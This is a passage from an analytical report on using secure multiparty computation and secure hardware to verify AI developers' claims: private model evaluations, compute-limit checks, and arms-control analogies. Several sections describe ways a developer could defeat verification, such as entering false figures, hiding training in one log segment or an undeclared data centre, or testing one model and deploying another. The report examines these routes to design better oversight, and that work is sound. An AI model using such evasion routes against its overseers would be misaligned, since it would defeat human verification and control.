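In Boston, the main benefit of MPC was relief from liability. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's notes, lawyers for the institution that was to hold the data worried that 200 companies and their employees could sue over a leak. Insurance might have eased that fear without MPC.

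MPC is also less certain to relieve organisations of liability than to keep data secret. The *Secure and Trustworthy Computing 2.0 Vision Statement* (2023) lists as an unanswered question who is liable when MPC fails. If European regulators treat shares as personal data, as their draft guidelines suggest, the organisations that run the servers will have legal duties even though they cannot read the data.

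The evidence that MPC ends bargaining is the weakest. The Danish team believed that MPC spared Danisco and the growers a long negotiation over a consultancy's security rules. In Estonia, the study of students avoided a negotiation over who would hold the linked records, but required several others over legal reviews, the source code and contracts among the hosts. Meiko Jensen, a speaker at the 2025 seminar, explained that, in general, every extra organisation that runs a server is a new party whose responsibilities under the GDPR the others must settle.

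MPC may save more time once a system is in place. Niek Bouman of Roseman Labs said that Rotterdam uses MPC to monitor its policy on developmental delays in toddlers, and that this cut the city's wait for results from a year and a half to one month. But Roseman Labs supplied the system, and Bouman did not explain in his summary how much of the saving came from easier agreement over the data.

MPC also lets data owners stop a study if they run a server themselves. The Estonian tax board's IT centre could end the study of students at any time by switching off its server. An ordinary contract can promise a veto, but a data owner who has already handed over a readable copy cannot enforce it by switching off a server.

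### How far to trust the record

Most accounts of these projects come from people who built the systems and have reason to present them favourably. Participants at the 2025 seminar concluded that cryptographers trying to persuade outsiders dwell too much on the weaknesses of their own technology. They warned against overselling MPC, but thought it might be necessary to hide uncertainty at first and show "(faux) confidence". Designers' explanations of why their projects succeeded may therefore leave out doubts or weaknesses.

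Published speeds need similar caution. The same participants had seen papers whose software contradicted the text or lacked important parts of the tests. They also complained that it is often unclear whether a running time includes preparing random numbers, which can be a large part of the work.

Researchers rarely publish accounts of failed projects. People in the field speak of a "PET (privacy-enhancing technology) graveyard", and Blanton and Kamm report that projects typically end up there when their research funding stops. The VAT prototype is a valuable exception because its builders published the tax board's objections.

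This gap may make the conditions seem to predict success better than they do. Suppose 100 projects met every condition, but only ten survived and only those ten published. Readers might conclude that any project meeting the conditions will succeed, when its real chance was one in ten. The published cases are better evidence that the conditions are necessary than that they are sufficient.

None of the projects had a control group. The closest substitute is the anonymised version of the students study. In the other cases, the comparison is with what participants said they would have done, or with what they did before and after.

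Independent work fills some of the gaps. The UaESMC interviews came from an EU project developing MPC, and one of the three authors worked at Cybernetica. The interviews are still useful because many of the answers were unwelcome to the project. Agahari and colleagues worked at a university and had not built the system they asked about, but it was hypothetical. Their interviewees learned about MPC from a short presentation and risked no data, so the answers show attitudes rather than behaviour.

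The outside review of SecureDNA examined a real system and found a flaw in its login procedure. Most of the other projects had no published review of this kind, so they may have had flaws that nobody reported.

A better catalogue of MPC projects would help test these conditions. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) describes a trial in which 16 practitioners used a registry of differential privacy projects and discussed what such a registry could offer. The Berkeley catalogue is a starting point for MPC, but a list of deployments alone would repeat the bias towards success. The catalogue would also have to include abandoned pilots, what the parties had tried before MPC, and why they stopped using MPC. The reason for stopping is missing even for the best-known case, the Danish auction.

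## What secure computation could check about an AI system, and at what cost

AI developers keep their training data, safety records and model weights secret. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. An outsider who wants to check a developer's claims therefore faces the same kind of obstacle that led banks and tax offices to try MPC. The table lists four checks that MPC could in principle perform.

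| Check | Input parties | Secret | Result | Most similar project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add up computing use or incidents | Several developers | Each developer's figures | Industry total | Boston pay study |
| Match training data against a list | Developer, owner of the list | The data and the list | Matches | SecureDNA |
| Run a private test on a private model | Evaluator, developer | The questions and the weights | Score | Google's password check |
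| Check that a training run stayed within a limit | Developer, perhaps its cloud provider | Details of the run | Yes or no | Estonian VAT prototype |

**Adding up figures** takes very little computation or communication. Suppose ten developers each split 100 figures, such as chip-hours used and incidents of various kinds, into shares for three computing parties. At 8 bytes a share, they send 24,000 bytes in total, and a laptop could add the shares in well under a second. The developers would need much longer to agree on what counts as an incident. The total could also reveal a lot about each developer, because few companies train the largest models.

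**Matching training data** would work much like DNA screening, with pieces of the developer's text in place of DNA orders and copyrighted or forbidden texts in place of hazards. This would catch copied passages but miss paraphrases. Because there are trillions of words to check, the developer might have to blind a thousand times as many items as the 4 billion logins on Google's list, but each item needs only a simple operation. Evaluators could use the same method to check whether their secret test questions had leaked into the training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of the 31 models it tested.

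**A private test** hides the evaluator's questions and the developer's model from the other side, just as the password check hides the user's login and Google's list. The questions must stay secret because a developer could train on them, even by accident, and some questions about weapons are dangerous in themselves. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explains that developers guard their weights because the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to train and a thief could misuse them. Under MPC, the computing parties would have to run the whole model on shares, which takes vastly more computation than adding or matching.

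**Checking a limit** can be cheap if the limit applies to a declared number. A common estimate of the computing in a training run is six times the number of parameters (weights) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. For 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

If the limit were 10²⁶, the computing parties could multiply the two hidden numbers, compare the result with the limit and reveal only whether the run was within it. But MPC could not confirm that the numbers described the real run.

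### Proposals for AI oversight

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early report on AI policy, discussed MPC mainly as a way to protect people's data, for example when researchers train a model on patient records. It warned that MPC can slow a computation by several orders of magnitude, so it works best for relatively simple computations.

In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) use "structured transparency" to mean arrangements that allow good uses of information without also allowing bad ones. They name five components: input privacy, output privacy, input verification, output verification and flow governance, which concerns who controls where information goes. MPC provides input privacy, and with malicious security it also helps to verify the output. It does little to stop outputs from leaking information (output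 privacy) or to detect false data (input verification), and these problems came up in most of the deployed projects.

The same research community later applied these ideas to AI in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023).

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a method that needs no cryptography and relies on the fact that chips exchange far more data when they train a model than when they run one. During training, groups of chips must constantly send each other gradients, which are the adjustments to the model's weights. When the finished model answers users, the groups only need to receive and send text. For Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters, the paper estimates 131 gigabytes a second for gradients and 85 kilobytes a second for text, a ratio of about 1.5 million to one.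 Inspectors who capped the connections between groups of chips could therefore let a data centre serve users but keep it from joining a large training run. The estimate assumes uncompressed data, so a developer that found a way to compress gradients heavily would narrow the gap.

### What the pilots computed

The main pilots used PySyft, open-source software from the nonprofit OpenMined. An outside researcher submits a program, the owner of the data or model approves it, and the researcher receives only the result. None of the pilots in the table used MPC to keep the data secret.

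| Year | Owner | Outside party | What they computed | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Dailymotion | Researchers | Whether its algorithm favoured suggestive videos | Access rules and code review |
| 2024 | Anthropic | UK AI Safety Institute | GPT-2's answers to biology questions | Secure hardware |
| 2026 | Google DeepMind | AVERI | Gemini's responses to unreleased safety prompts | Secure hardware |
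| 2026 | Google DeepMind | Singapore AI Safety Institute | Gemini's responses to prompts about harmful content in Singapore | Secure hardware |

Beers and Toner (2025) describe the first two in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*. The French video site Dailymotion put data about its recommendations on a secure server and gave the researchers invented data to use while developing their program. Dailymotion then reviewed the program and ran it on the real data. The researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

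The 2024 pilot tested whether a company and a government institute could agree on a joint computation. The pilot used GPT-2, a public model from 2019, instead of one of Anthropic's own models, and five rows of a public biology dataset instead of secret questions. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call. Moving the data and computing the answers took only 71 seconds, and writing and approving the program took the rest. The Boston team likewise spent far longer explaining its protocol than running it.

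Beers and Toner concluded that developers could no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive excuses for refusing access to outside researchers. That conclusion was premature, because neither side in the 2024 pilot had risked anything secret. Beers and Toner also point out that the owners in both pilots could refuse any question, and suggest that legislation should require owners to accept important ones.

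The 2026 pilots did use secrets. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary model. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, tested it on prompts that the benchmark organisation MLCommons had never shown to any model. The prompts covered subjects such as cyberattacks, self-harm, and chemical and biological weapons. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that nobody had done this before with both sides' real secrets. The test is good evidence that two organisations will accept this arrangement, but weaker evidence that it works for the largest models, because Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single GPU. The technical report also omits the scores, the number of prompts and the running time.

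In March 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed to work with OpenMined to research confidential testing (NIST, 2026, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*). In August, Google Cloud and MLCommons launched a service that tests medical AI models on patient data inside secure hardware (Mitchell, 2026, *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*).

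### A thousand questions under MPC

Running a language model under MPC has become much faster, but it is still slow. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites an earlier result of about five minutes per token for LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. Published figures for these older systems vary. The same paper gives about 8 minutes per token for the BumbleBee system, while *Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model* (2025) gives almost 14 minutes for the same system.

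Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) tested FuseFSS, one of the fastest recent systems, on LLaMA-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Two servers hold shares of the user's text. Before each comparison or similar operation, they add a random mask to the hidden number and reveal only the masked version. They then compute shares of the correct result using one-time keys that a third party, called a dealer, prepared in advance. The servers can use each mask only once, because if they masked 42 and 35 with the same number, 50, they would see 92 and 85 and learn that the secrets differ by 7. Every run therefore needs fresh keys, and a language model needs an enormous number of them.

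| Tokens processed in one run | Time | One-time keys |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6.2 seconds | 83 GB |
| 32 | 7.7 seconds | 109 GB |
| 64 | 10.6 seconds | 160 GB |

These times are for one run through the model, which produces one new token. A test of 1,000 questions with 500-token answers needs 500,000 tokens. At 6.2 seconds per token, the test would take about 36 days. It would also use up about 42 million gigabytes of keys, which would take another 25 days to generate unless the dealer worked in parallel.

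The test would take 36 days only if the servers can store their earlier work in hidden form and process just a few new tokens in each run. *CryptoGen* (2026), which combines homomorphic encryption with MPC, shows that such storage is possible. Without it, the servers would have to process the question and the whole answer so far for every new token. If questions are 50 tokens long, the average run would cover about 300 tokens. Extrapolating linearly from the times in the table gives 32 seconds for a run of that length and about six months for the test.

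A real audit would take longer still, for several reasons.

- **Secret weights.** Ma and colleagues treated the weights as public and hid only the user's text. Hiding the weights too would turn most of the model's multiplications into multiplications of two hidden numbers.
- **Network delays.** Ma and colleagues estimate that for BERT-base, a much smaller model, a run of 1.1 seconds would take 3.4 seconds on a local network and 9.9 over a longer distance.
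- **Cheating.** FuseFSS has only semi-honest security, and it assumes that the two servers do not collude. Xue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing*, estimate that malicious security would raise the one-time material for a LLaMA2-7B query from 256 GB to 563 GB. They calculated the higher figure with a performance model and did not measure it on a running system.
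- **Size.** The largest models have more than a trillion parameters. If the time grew in proportion to size, a trillion parameters would turn 36 days into about 12 years.

The questions don't depend on each other, so 36 pairs of servers could finish the 36-day test in a day. Multiple-choice questions would save even more time, because the model only produces one token for each. A thousand such questions of 64 tokens each would take about three hours. A private test under MPC is therefore realistic today for a small model giving short answers, but not for a leading model writing long ones.

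Zero-knowledge proofs address a different worry, that the developer might secretly answer with another model. The developer still sees the questions, because it has to run the model on them. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's FlashProve needs 58.8 seconds to prove one token from Llama 4, a model with 400 billion parameters, and that checking the proof takes about 21 seconds. Proving all 500,000 tokens would take a single GPU about 11 months, but an evaluator could ask for proofs of 1,000 tokens chosen at random, which would take about 16 hours. Merbaum and colleagues' own system checks several tokens a second, but it works only if the weights are public.

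### Training under MPC

Research on training language models under MPC has so far focused on small adjustments to already trained models. Training is harder than running a model because it adds many more operations on hidden numbers. These come from backpropagation, which works backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change.

Earlier systems avoided much of this work. *PriFFT* (2025), which has semi-honest security, leaves the main body of the model unchanged and trains only small parts at the end. *SecP-Tuning* (2025) hides both the data and the weights, but it replaces backpropagation with a method that only runs the model forwards. *VeilTune* (Ma, November 2026) appears to be the first protocol to fine-tune a language model with backpropagation entirely under MPC. It trains a small add-on to a model whose weights are public.

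None of this comes close to training a large model from scratch. When Meta trained Llama 3.1, each group of chips processed 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens every 6.2 seconds, or about 21,000 tokens a second. FuseFSS processes about six tokens a second on a model one fiftieth the size, without backpropagation. The comparison is rough, because each of Meta's groups contained many more chips, but the gap is far too large to close by adding hardware. An inspector could not check a training limit by repeating the run under MPC, and would have to use the run's records or measurements of the data centre instead.

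### Secure hardware as the faster rival

A secure hardware enclave avoids nearly all of this overhead because the chip computes on readable data inside a protected area.

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate that vouches for the key.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The company that owns the computer cannot read it.
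3. The chip signs a fingerprint of all the software in the enclave.
4. The developer and the evaluator each compare this fingerprint with that of the software they have reviewed. If it matches, the developer sends the weights and the evaluator sends the questions, both encrypted.

Trask and colleagues give the slowdown as less than 5%, citing the chipmaker NVIDIA, and *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* cites tests that found less than 7%. If an unprotected GPU generates 50 tokens a second, the 500,000-token test takes 2 hours and 47 minutes, and a 7% slowdown adds 12 minutes.

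| Method | Time for 500,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Older MPC result, LLaMA-7B | 4.8 years |
| FuseFSS without stored work, LLaMA-3.1-8B | About 6 months |
| FuseFSS with stored work, LLaMA-3.1-8B | About 36 days |
| Secure GPU at 50 tokens a second | About 3 hours |

The GPU itself needs this protection, because ordinary processors run models much more slowly. *SpliTEE* (2026) found that a model in an enclave on an ordinary processor ran about 14 times slower than on an unprotected GPU. Almost all of the slowdown came from the processor, which was 13 times slower than the GPU even without the enclave. Microsoft already sells access to language models inside enclaves, and Anthropic has published its own design, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026).

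In exchange for this speed, both parties have to trust the chipmaker. The protection fails if the secrets in the chip leak or the chipmaker mishandles the keys behind its certificates. The lowest layers of software on the chip are closed, so outsiders cannot check them. Researchers have also broken earlier enclaves, for example by measuring side effects of a computation or causing faults in the chip.

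The parties must also trust the software in the enclave, since it could send the questions out. But a developer may want to hide the code that runs its model, as the Estonian tax board's analysts wanted to hide their rules. Trask and colleagues propose a partial solution, in which the developer blacks out the secret parts of its code. The enclave then guarantees that those parts use only operations from an approved list, which would include multiplying two tables of numbers but not sending a message.

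In the 2026 pilots, AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect, because removing Google's proprietary components would have taken too much engineering. Google also owned the cloud, and its own service signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", but this is true only if Google's verification service and hidden code did what Google said. An evaluator that suspected Google of wanting the prompts would need a different cloud provider, or at least a different verifier.

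MPC can avoid this dependence on a manufacturer if the developer and the evaluator are the two computing parties and the protocol has malicious security. The fastest MPC systems don't meet these conditions because they rely on a dealer to prepare the keys. Xue and colleagues propose replacing the dealer with a small protected module beside each server's GPU, and estimate that BERT-base would then run with malicious security in about 4 seconds instead of 44. But they acknowledge that, because the modules can read the data, the cryptography for hidden comparisons adds no formal secrecy over having the modules compute the answers directly.

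## When a party gains from supplying false data

Suppose three AI developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, have agreed to keep every training run below 10²⁶ operations. None wants to tell the others how much computing it used, so each enters the size of its largest run into an MPC protocol that reveals only whether all three are within the limit. The figures below are in units of 10²⁶ operations, so the limit is 1.

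| | Largest run | Figure entered | Comparison inside the protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 0.6 | 0.6 | Below 1 |
| Birch | 0.9 | 0.9 | Below 1 |
| Cedar | 3.0 | 0.8 | Below 1 |

The protocol runs perfectly. It keeps every figure secret and reports that all three developers comply, although Cedar used three times the limit.

Malicious security would not have helped, because it does not ensure that inputs are true. *Computer-aided proofs for multiparty computation with active security* (2018) calls supplying a false input "input substitution". Malicious security stops a party from basing its false number on the others' secret inputs. That matters in an auction, but Cedar doesn't need to know its rivals' figures to cheat, because the limit is public.

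In the Danish auction, farmers had to trade on their bids, so a false bid would have cost them money. Cedar has no similar obligation to act on its figure, so someone has to check the figure against evidence from outside the protocol.

### Commitments made in advance

Cedar could publish a hash of its training log every week, which would commit it to the log's contents without revealing them. If Cedar had to publish each hash before anyone set a limit or chose what to ask, it would not know which entries to falsify. Similarly, the Estonian tax records were reliable because they predated the study of students.

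This assumes that developers can't anticipate the rules. But governments and researchers discuss computing limits for years, so a careful cheat would understate its computing from the first week. A commitment to a false log is as binding as a commitment to a true one. A commitment becomes useful when someone may later open part of the log and compare it with other evidence.

### Signed readings from chips and meters

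Cedar's figure would be more credible if it came from the chips. Each chip could count its own operations and sign the count with a key that the chip's owner cannot extract, and the MPC protocol could check the signatures before adding the counts. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) writes that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' self-reported computing figures. NVIDIA's H100 chip already counts operations, but its counters are meant for debugging and accessible to the chip's firmware, so they offer little protection against a determined owner. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

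A signature shows which chip produced a reading and that nobody changed it afterwards, but not that the chip counted correctly. Someone could have tampered with the chip's design or manufacture, and Cedar could tamper with it during the years it sits in Cedar's own building. Cedar could also leave out the readings from some of its chips, which nobody would notice without a complete list of the chips.

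Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a design that doesn't need a chip both sides trust. Devices on the cables into and out of a data centre would hash all the traffic and send the hashes to the verifier. A passive optical splitter would give the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives, so the operator could confirm that no secrets leak. Later, the verifier would pick hashes at random, and the operator would have to supply the matching data to a protected facility that repeats the computation. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

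This is still a design, although Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. It also leaves a gap that matters for Cedar, because devices on the outside cables make it hard to send out the results of a secret training run but do not prevent the run itself. Guards would have to make sure that nobody added another cable or carried the finished model out on a disk.

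### Proofs of the training run

A more ambitious remedy is to prove that a committed model came from a stated training run. In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could cover every step of the run without revealing the data or the weights. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a fairly small image model. At that rate, a run of a million steps would take 28 years to prove. They conclude that proving every step is impractical for large language models with current techniques.

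Checking a random sample is much cheaper. In *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), the trainer divides a run into short segments, saves the weights at the start and end of each, and commits to them as the run proceeds. The verifier then picks segments at random, repeats them and compares the results. If a share *s* of the segments is fabricated and the verifier checks *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one is

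1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*.

If a tenth of the run is fabricated, 29 checks have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.9²⁹) of catching at least one fabricated segment. Repeating segments was essential, because statistical tests could not tell honest runs from fabricated ones that replayed genuine statistics. Nguyen and colleagues tested only models with up to 500,000 parameters.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, tested a related method on language models with up to 2 billion parameters. It made training at most 19% slower. The method relies on a small program that signs the training record and runs in scrambled form on the trainer's own computers. It assumes that the trainer cannot alter or imitate this program. This is a strong assumption, which may be reasonable if the trainer is a researcher who wants a place on a public leaderboard, but is much less so if the trainer is a state with its own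 intelligence agency.

Random checks also work badly if a cheat concentrates the fraud. Suppose Cedar's log has 10,000 segments and Cedar hid all its undeclared training in one of them. The verifier's 29 checks would have a 0.3% chance of picking that segment. But the hidden training would probably change the weights a lot, so the verifier should first check the segments where the weights changed most. An early method called Proof-of-Learning did this, and *ReplayAudit* (2026) combines such clues with random selection. Cedar could spread the hidden training over many segments to make each change smaller, but random checks would then be more likely to find it.

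Cedar could also do the extra training before the declared run begins and present the result as its starting point, which is why Liu and Sharma's verifier has to know the starting weights. A harder case is a developer that secretly trains a large model and uses it to write the training data for a smaller one. The record of the smaller run would be completely true but leave out most of the computing behind the model.

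### Records held by suppliers

A protocol could compare Cedar's declaration with figures from its chip seller, cloud provider and power company, and reveal only mismatches. The Estonian VAT prototype did something similar when it matched sellers' invoices with buyers'.

For example, suppose each of Cedar's chips does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's top speed, and uses one kilowatt including cooling. The run that Cedar declared would need 56 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and the real one 208. If the power company reports 208, Cedar will have to explain the difference. But it can say that the other chips were answering customers' questions, and an electricity meter can't show otherwise. Ansari points out that nobody has published the false alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Electricity figures are better for showing that a developer kept to the limit,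 because at this efficiency, one whose data centres used less than 69 gigawatt-hours in total could not have broken it.

Ansari rates cloud billing records as usable today, but they do not cover chips that a developer owns. Sales records cover those chips better, because very few companies make advanced chips and the memory they use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that these companies already document how parts move along the supply chain.

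Cross-checks depend on the supplier being independent of the developer. A chip company that wants to be paid has reason to record its sales correctly. A power company gives no independent evidence if it belongs to the developer, or to a government that is helping the developer cheat.

### Random inspections and penalties

None of these checks is certain to catch Cedar, but they don't have to be. Cheating does not pay if

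probability of detection × penalty > gain from cheating.

Suppose the extra training is worth $400 million to Cedar. Inspectors visit 8 of its 20 data centres each year, and if they visit the right one, they find the violation 80% of the time. The chance of detection is 8/20 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the penalty has to exceed $1.25 billion. Over three years the chance rises to 1 − 0.68³ = 0.686, and a penalty of about $583 million is enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the same probabilities for data protection audits and argues that improving detection matters more than auditing more often. The three-year figure assumes that the evidence lasts into the third year.

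*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) explains why raising the penalty for cheating can fail to reduce cheating if inspectors choose how often to inspect. In the standard model, they inspect at a rate equal to the gain from cheating divided by the penalty. With a gain of $400 million and a penalty of $2 billion, they inspect 20% of the time. If the penalty doubles, they inspect 10% of the time and the amount of cheating stays the same. An agreement should therefore fix the inspection rate in advance.

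Between states, no court can impose a fine of this size, so the penalty is usually that the other side stops complying. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause AI development. In the main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and the other side doesn't respond, and 1.0 if the other side finds out in time and the race resumes. Cheating without a response gains a country 0.7 over complying, and timely detection lowers the cheater's payoff by 2.2, so the chance of timely detection has to be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%, to remove the incentive to cheat.

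That deters a country that weighs the odds as the model assumes. A country that cheats anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that rate to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which is over three times what either country would pay for in the example.

Detection also has to come early enough for the other side to respond. Chips keep accumulating during a pause, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster. In Gan's example, the time left to respond falls from 12 months at the start to less than six after two years, and after about 19 months the countries would no longer find the agreement worth its monitoring costs. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. But they suggest that an annual MPC declaration could be too slow, even if every figure in it were eventually checked.

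### Testing one model and deploying another

A developer can also mislead with accurate data. If Cedar has a safe model and a dangerous one, it can submit the safe one for testing and sell the dangerous one.

Liang and colleagues' protocol prevents part of this. The developer commits to its weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, then must prove that those weights produced the score. It therefore can't retrain the model to suit the questions or swap in another model. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. The proof uses a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers, so even an honest developer tests a slightly different model from the one it sells.

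The remaining step is to link the committed weights to the model that customers use. An auditor could pose as a customer, collect answers, and later demand proof that the committed weights produced some of them. By the same sampling formula, if a tenth of the answers came from another model, demanding proof for 29 randomly chosen answers would probably expose the substitution. But the auditor would learn nothing this way about a model that Cedar uses only inside the company.

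### Runs that nobody declared

An omission is harder to detect than a false figure, because inspectors have nothing to check. Cedar could enter a true figure for one run and leave out another, or train in a data centre that inspectors do not know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats finding hidden data centres as a separate task from checking declared ones.

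The difficulty of that task depends on the size of the data centre. The table shows the visible signs described in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) and the time each site would need for a forbidden run, again at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip.

| Chips (H100 or equivalent) | What is visible from outside | Time to reach 10²⁶ | Time to reach 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Large cooling plant, unusual on a small building | 289 days | 3 days |
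| 1,000 | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 8 years | 29 days |
| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container | 79 years | 289 days |

In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 chips) but missed all four smaller ones. It is therefore fairly hard to break a limit of 10²⁶ from a single site small enough to escape notice, but easier to break a limit of 10²⁴. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) uses the lower limit and would have inspectors rerun declared workloads, which would not reveal an undeclared site. Limits will also have to fall as better algorithms let developers build a model of a given ability with less computing.

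These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state that tried could conceal 10,000, and perhaps as many as 100,000. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines underwater sites as one possible hiding place, though it is unclear whether anyone could build one large enough to train a leading model. Chip sales give a rough upper limit on how many chips a secret site could hold. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that further work would still leave about a million unaccounted for.

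People may be the best source of information, because a hidden data centre needs builders, engineers and suppliers, and any of them might talk. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes and interviews are closer to ready than monitoring devices, which they expect cheats to get around until much more research is done. But they say the value of whistleblowers depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are.

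### Declarations and warheads in arms control

Nuclear negotiators have faced the same problems of false and missing declarations. The United States wanted North Korea to list all its nuclear sites. North Korea had reason to fear that the listed sites would become targets if the talks failed.

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten) proposes that North Korea commit to the full list at once and reveal it one site at a time. The paper divides the map into 151,200 points about a mile apart. North Korea would write an entry for each point, saying what is there or that nothing is, and hash each entry. It would then hash the hashes in pairs and repeat this with the results until one hash remained. Its diplomats could bring that hash to the talks on a piece of paper. To reveal a site later, North Korea would hand over its entry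 and about 18 other hashes. The inspectors could then recompute the final hash and confirm that the entry had been there from the start, without learning about any other site.

Inspectors would still have to visit each revealed site to see whether the entry was true. To find omissions, the United States could name a suspicious place and ask North Korea to open the entry for it. If the entry said nothing was there, inspectors would go and look. The risk of such a visit would give North Korea a reason to make the list complete, but only if visits happen.

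A country could commit to a list of its data centres in the same way. The inspectors would again depend on satellites and informants to decide which empty entries to question.

Another proposal would let an inspector confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning how it is built. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes firing neutrons through the object at a set of detectors that the owner has already partly filled with counts. Suppose both sides agree on a total of 1,000 per detector, and a real warhead adds 300 to a particular one. The owner secretly loads that detector with 700. A real warhead brings every detector to about 1,000, which reveals nothing about the design, while a fake that adds 450 brings this one to 1,150.

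The owner could cheat by loading 550 into the detectors meant for the fake. The inspector therefore decides at the last moment which set of detectors goes with which object. If one object is fake, the owner has a 50% chance of getting the match right each time, and less than one chance in a thousand of getting it right ten times in a row.

This shows only that the objects are the same. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015) point out in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* that the objects could all be empty containers. Somebody has to establish by other means that at least one is a real warhead, then guard it so nobody can replace it. An account from Princeton University suggests letting inspectors choose some of the objects from deployed missiles, since at least some of the warheads on those missiles must be real. Proofs about AI models have a similar gap. They can show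 that two sets of weights match, but someone still has to establish that one of them is the model in use.

No treaty appears to have used either method. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, explain that treaties have mostly limited missiles and bombers, which are easier to count than warheads. UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, was still proposing cryptographic declarations as a way for a state to show that randomly chosen missile silos are empty.

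Treaties have used simpler physical measurements. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the similar-looking SS-25, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no equivalent measurement shows whether an AI system will cause harm. Power use and chip numbers are physical, so a limit on computing is easier to verify than a limit on what a model can do.

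### Whether secrecy makes honesty cheaper

So far Cedar has been determined to cheat. Defenders of MPC can reply that many parties withhold or distort information for more ordinary reasons. A developer that obeys the limit might still refuse to declare its computing, because rivals could use the figure to work out how large its next model will be. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman, whom Gan cites, argue that arms control is rare because the openness it requires can endanger a country. If MPC removes that danger, more parties can safely tell the truth.

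This could also help inspectors find the others. Suppose one developer out of ten has broken the limit and refuses to declare, and six honest developers also refuse, to protect their secrets. An inspector who picks one of the seven at random has one chance in seven of finding the violator. If five of the six honest developers agree to take part because MPC is available, the chance rises to one in two. Cheaper checks could also make agreements last longer. In Gan's example, halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement worthwhile until about month 32 instead of month 19.

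The argument is convincing for honest parties that fear disclosure, and the North Korean proposal relies on the same reasoning. But the argument does much less to address Cedar, which gains the value of the forbidden run by lying. If everyone else took part, Cedar would join and enter 0.8 rather than keep refusing.

Secrecy may even make it safer for Cedar to lie. If Cedar had to publish its figure, an employee, a supplier or a rival might recognise it as false, but they cannot do that if they never see it. Letting inspectors open a few committed figures at random, as bank supervisors could, would restore some of the risk of being caught, but each developer would have to accept that an inspector might read its figure.

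## Who would run the computation between rivals

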